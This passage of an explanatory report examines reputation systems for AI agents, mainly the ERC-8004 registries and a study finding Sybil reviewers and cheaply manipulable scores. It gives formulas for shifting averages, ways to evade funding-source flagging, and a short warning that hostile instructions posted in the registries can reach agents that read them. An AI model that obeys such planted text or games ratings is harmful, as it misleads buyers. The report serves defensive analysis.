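The same simulations showed when pooling fails. Agents that gave every other agent the worst rating did little harm while they were a minority, but as they approached half of the raters, the system began to rate nearly all the honest agents as untrustworthy. Groups that praised their own members also escaped detection once they were no longer a minority. If identities are easy to create, one attacker can create enough of them to form a majority, and Chard and colleagues acknowledge that such Sybil attacks remain a fundamental threat.

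They also tried the rating method on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. A language model rated three comments from each of 5,000 active agents, and its ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' upvotes (0.03). A second model's ratings broadly agreed with the first's (a correlation of 0.85), but both models rated only comments, so the test didn't measure whether the agents would do a paid job well.

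Warnings in Cairn can also be hard to find. When the researchers searched by describing a task, the tool an agent had used appeared in the top five results 72% of the time if its reviews were mostly good or mixed, but only 34% of the time if they were mostly bad. An agent that finds no complaints about a supplier this way shouldn't conclude that there are none. It should look the supplier up by name.

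Cairn weights each rating by how strong the rater considers its own evidence. It doesn't factor in the rater's reputation, so a new false identity can have as much influence as an agent that has given accurate ratings for years. EigenTrust's weighting would remove most of that influence, but it would also discount an honest newcomer that was the first to notice a fault.

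## The ERC-8004 reputation registry in use

Most of the evidence about EigenTrust and Cairn comes from simulations, in which the researchers decide who cheats. With ERC-8004, a draft standard for public registries of AI agents, researchers can study ratings that strangers have posted. Its registries run on blockchains, public records that many computers keep jointly so that no single party can rewrite them. Anyone can read the registries, and anyone with a digital wallet can write to them for a small fee.

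De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025. It proposed an identity registry that lists agents, a reputation registry that collects feedback about them, and a validation registry for independent checks of their work. The identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on two cheaper networks, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, a few days later.

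### From registration to a review

Suppose a company offers an agent that reviews supply contracts. To register it, the company calls the identity registry, which creates a numbered token and assigns it to the company's wallet. The token links to a registration file containing the agent's name, a description and the addresses where other agents can reach it, such as its A2A address.

The café chain's purchasing agent finds the entry, opens the file and looks up feedback on the other agent. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain software company Alchemy, describes how the deal could continue. The two agents agree on the task over A2A, and the purchasing agent pays through x402, a protocol for paying for web services in digital currency. After receiving the contract review, it posts a rating to the reputation registry and can include a reference to the payment.

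| Information | Location |
|---|---|
| The agent's number, owner, payment wallet and link to its file | Identity registry |
| Its description and contact addresses | The linked file |
| The rating, up to two tags and whether the reviewer has withdrawn it | Reputation registry |
| The link to a written review, and the review's hash | The blockchain's event log |
| The written review and any proof of payment | The linked file |
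| The supply contract and the agent's report on it | Outside the system |

The blockchain protects a rating from alteration but doesn't store the work being rated. A reviewer can withdraw a rating, which marks it as withdrawn but doesn't delete it. Anyone can respond to a rating, so a company could show that it refunded an unhappy customer.

A rating can contain very little information. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a record from 6 February that gives an agent on Ethereum a score of 100 and the tags "gas-efficient" and "secure". The comment praises ERC-8004 and mentions nothing the agent did. QuickNode marks the record "hash mismatch", a warning that the written review does not match the hash posted with it.

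The first draft of ERC-8004 let a client rate an agent only if the agent had authorised the client to do so when accepting the task. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The registries that went live have neither restriction, and any wallet can rate an agent unless the wallet belongs to the agent's owner or operator. The old rule would have stopped strangers from attacking an agent's record. But an agent could have refused permission to customers it expected to disappoint, while granting permission to false identities it controlled.

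The registries are also a shared workspace, so hostile text in them can reach any agent that reads them. In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, the developer Tiago Merlini Ferrão warns that nobody can remove text once it is on a blockchain. He proposes that agents delete suspicious phrases and label the rest as outside material, but acknowledges that attackers can disguise their instructions.

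### Who had registered by May 2026

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every entry in the identity and reputation registries on the three networks up to 13 May 2026. There were 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
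| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Few of the registered agents were available for hire. On Ethereum, 53% had no registration file, and on Base 37% had none. The paper's abstract describes the services in the second row as live, but the researchers checked only that they could open a valid file listing a service, so some of these agents may not have worked either. The same description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, almost all on BSC.

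Bulk registration can be legitimate. One account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. It is also legitimate to reserve a name before launching an agent. Still, the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents the café chain could use.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

The reputation registry returns the average of whichever ratings the buyer selects, by reviewer or by tag, so it has no official score. According to the standard, averaging everybody's ratings makes the score vulnerable to Sybil attacks. Xiong and colleagues still test the unfiltered average, as the most permissive way to read the registry, and then consider whether the filters would help. They set four conditions that a score must meet before buyers can trust it, and find that the registry meets none of them.

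Ratings can be averaged meaningfully only if they measure the same thing on the same scale. If one customer gives the contract reviewer 90 out of 100 and another gives it 4.5 out of 5, both are very satisfied, but the average is 47.25. The registry accepts both numbers because its designers wanted it to hold many kinds of measurement. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 were amounts of revenue, and 2,946 other records had the tag "trade" and a value of zero, which probably meant "false". Averaging only the ratings that share a tag doesn't solve the problem, since reviewers on Ethereum used the tag "review" for both scores out of 5 and scores out of 100.

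A few hostile ratings must not be able to move the score at will. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker can change the average to any target τ with a single rating of

v = (n + 1)·τ − n·m.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero, and the registry accepts values as low as −10³⁸. Limiting ratings to 100 would prevent this, but an attacker could still raise an average by posting several top ratings. The number needed is

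k = n·(τ − m)/(100 − τ),

rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four more ratings of 100 to reach 90. Among the agents whose ratings appeared to use a 100-point scale, the median agent needed only one, and 68% to 88% needed five or fewer, depending on the network.

Xiong and colleagues suggest using the median rating instead of the average, because an attacker then has to supply about half of the ratings to control the result. This protects an agent with hundreds of honest ratings. But rated agents on Ethereum had only two ratings each on average, and an attacker could outnumber two honest ratings with three false ones for about 17 cents.

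Ratings are also useful only if they come from real interactions. Reviewers can cite a payment or a task in the linked file, but the registry doesn't require or check this, and about 99% of records cite neither. Since real customers might not cite their payments, Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments by the reviewers on Base. Only 6.2% of the reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses, to any recipient.

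That test misses customers who used a free service or paid in some other way, and it may also miss those who pay through another company. A developer in the *ERC-8004* thread describes businesses that keep their funds with a regulated custodian, which signs payments with its own key. The proof of payment then names the custodian instead of the agent that bought the service. If the custodian also signs the feedback, the agent's financial history does not carry over when the business moves to another custodian.

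The last condition is that manipulating a score must cost more than the attacker could gain from it. A single rating was enough to raise the median agent's average to 90 or to destroy a good average, so either attack cost $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. The median paid agent on Base had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the attack. The $0.70 figure covers only agents whose payments the researchers could trace, and it measures past income, not what an attacker would gain. It also shows how small the market was. The study did not measure whether manipulated ratings had caused anyone to lose money.

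### Reviewers with the same source of funds

A new wallet needs currency to pay the fee for its first rating, and the blockchain shows where that currency came from. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funds back through earlier wallets to their source. They flagged reviewers who shared a source, including a source on another network, as Sybil identities. They then removed all the flagged reviewers' ratings and recalculated the scores.

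| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings on the remaining agents' scores | +11.0 points | −9.1 points | −0.2 points |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different shares of agents left with no feedback: 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%.)

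The behaviour of some groups of reviewers suggests that one party controlled each group. On BSC, a single wallet funded 20 reviewers that posted 21,863 records, about three-quarters of all feedback on that network, and 73% of those records gave a score of 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them then made no further transactions.

The method can miss coordinated reviewers. Those 80 wallets got their funds through a smart contract (a program on the blockchain), and the flagging rule excludes such funds. The researchers found the group by separately tracing who operated the contract. An attacker could also avoid the rule by funding each wallet from a different source.

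Honest reviewers can also share a funding source. A company may give all its users a little currency to start with, and exchanges often pay many customers from one wallet. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts as funders but don't describe doing the same for exchanges.

On Base, 92.6% of the records with proof of payment came from flagged reviewers. Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that a claimed proof means little, since anyone can invent one. But 669 of the 770 records with a proof contain a payment code that matches a real transaction, nearly always a payment into one marketplace's escrow account, so roughly 600 or more of the flagged records cite real payments. Shared funding alone doesn't show whether the reviewers were paying themselves, citing other people's payments, or were real customers whose wallets the same company had funded.

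Not all the flagged ratings look like advertising, either. On Ethereum they raised scores, most of all for agents that listed a service, which fits an attempt to attract customers. On BSC they mostly lowered scores. On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents had no registration file, and 98.5% of those had flagged ratings, even though people have little reason to promote an agent that nobody can contact. Many of these ratings could have come from programs that automatically rated every agent in the registry, with no intent to deceive, but a buyer would still be wrong to count them as independent opinions.

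### Tying feedback to payments

Xiong and colleagues recommend changes to both registries. A standard test would separate working agents from reserved names. Each tag would have a fixed unit and range, and the default score would use a median or a similar statistic. The registry would limit how much any one reviewer can affect an agent's score, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Wallets that share an identity or a source of funds would share one limit, so a reviewer could not get around it by opening more wallets. Influencing a score would also cost more when more money depends on it.

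Their most important proposal is to require each rating to include evidence of a real transaction. If that is impractical at first, the registry should at least count ratings with and without evidence separately. The evidence would be useful only if the registry confirmed that the payment went to the agent's own wallet before the reviewer posted the rating.

Requiring payment would make false ratings more expensive, but a seller can still buy from itself. Suppose it pays its own agent $10 from each of 50 wallets, through a service that charges 2%. It gets back $490 of the $500, so 50 false ratings cost it $10 plus network fees. Without the payment requirement, 50 ratings on Base cost about 14 cents. The increase would deter somebody who wants to fill the registry with false ratings, but not a seller hoping to win a $1,000 contract. The requirement would also exclude honest reviews of free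 services and make it easier for competitors to see who buys from whom.

Some developers already link ratings to payments. In the *ERC-8004* thread, the developer of Assay Protocol reports that its escrow system, which holds a buyer's money until the work is complete, posts a rating only after settling the payment. Buyers could count only ratings from such systems, but they would then depend on the systems' operators to judge whether the work was complete.

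*AgentValve* (2026) instead limits the influence of false identities through a network in which each agent limits how much trust it extends to others. As in EigenTrust, a group of false identities can then receive only as much trust as honest agents extend to the group, however many members it has.

### The response and later changes

Xiong and colleagues sent their main findings to the Ethereum team that proposed the standard, and revised their paper after receiving its feedback. They don't report what the team told them. In the revised paper, they emphasise that the open format was intentional and that the standard leaves scoring and protection against Sybil attacks to other services. The standard's designers had already warned, in the later draft on Ethereum's site, that false identities could inflate an agent's reputation, and they expected others to build systems for rating the reviewers.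 Xiong and colleagues found that such systems did not yet exist.

A critic in the *ERC-8004* thread argues that the standard promises more than this. Its abstract describes a way to deal with agents "without pre-existing trust", which the critic takes to mean that the protocol itself handles trust rather than just recording a value.

The core rules had apparently not changed by 9 September 2026, when Singh described a registry with no official score that accepted ratings from any wallet the agent did not control. He noted that the standard was still a draft and its interfaces could change. A few projects have fixed parts of the problem for their own users, but not for buyers that read the registry directly. Nuwa limits ratings to 0–100, and Helixa ignores the raw average and calculates its own score for agents on Base.

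### The missing validation registry

The validation registry would let the contract-review agent ask a named validator to check its work. The agent would post a hash of the material, and the validator would respond with a score from 0 to 100. A validator could rerun the task with its own money at risk, check a hardware attestation or verify a zero-knowledge proof.

This registry was not in use on the main networks during the study. QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs*, last updated on 26 April 2026, lists it only on test networks, where nothing of value is at stake. In September, Singh reported that the developers had withdrawn it to rework it with hardware attestation specialists, and that it was still not part of the official release. Companies that need validation can connect a provider of their choice, such as EigenCloud.

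Deploying the registry would not by itself solve the problem with reputation, because the agent's owner or operator chooses the validator. A dishonest seller could choose a friend or a second company that it owns. The standard leaves payments and penalties for validators to each validation service, so the café chain would have to decide which validators to believe, much as it now does with reviewers.

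### Cheap identities, missing evidence and a young market

The same rules applied on all three networks, but posting a rating cost about 20 times as much on Ethereum as on Base. Flagged reviewers contributed 41.4% of the feedback on Ethereum, compared with 92.6% on Base. Higher fees may discourage mass rating, but the networks also attract different users and projects, so price may not be the main reason for the difference. Even on Ethereum, a rating cost only a few cents, which would not deter anyone who wanted to promote or attack a specific agent.

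The reviews also lack evidence of transactions, so even if every wallet belonged to a different person, a buyer couldn't tell which reviewers had been customers. Checking payments would help with this, but it wouldn't show whether two paying wallets belonged to the same person.

Because the market was young, many agents had no ratings left once the researchers removed the flagged ones. In a busy market, ratings from real customers would remain, but BSC and Base had few to begin with. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well reputation would work with plenty of honest ratings. A larger market would supply more of them, but it would also increase the reward for cheating, and a false rating on Base would still cost less than a cent.

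A marketplace operator could avoid much of this by accepting ratings only from customers who have completed a purchase. But the operator could also favour certain sellers or hide complaints, which ERC-8004's designers wanted to prevent. Xiong and colleagues didn't study such a marketplace, so their results don't show how much this vetting would improve the ratings.

Ratings could mislead customers even if every rater were honest. Singh notes that an agent's identity is an ordinary token that its owner can sell. When the token changes hands, the registry clears the payment wallet but keeps the ratings, so the current owner may have bought the agent's record rather than earned it. Singh advises customers to check for changes of ownership before relying on an agent's history. The blockchain records every token sale, but this check would miss an owner replacing the model behind the agent, which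 the blockchain does not record.
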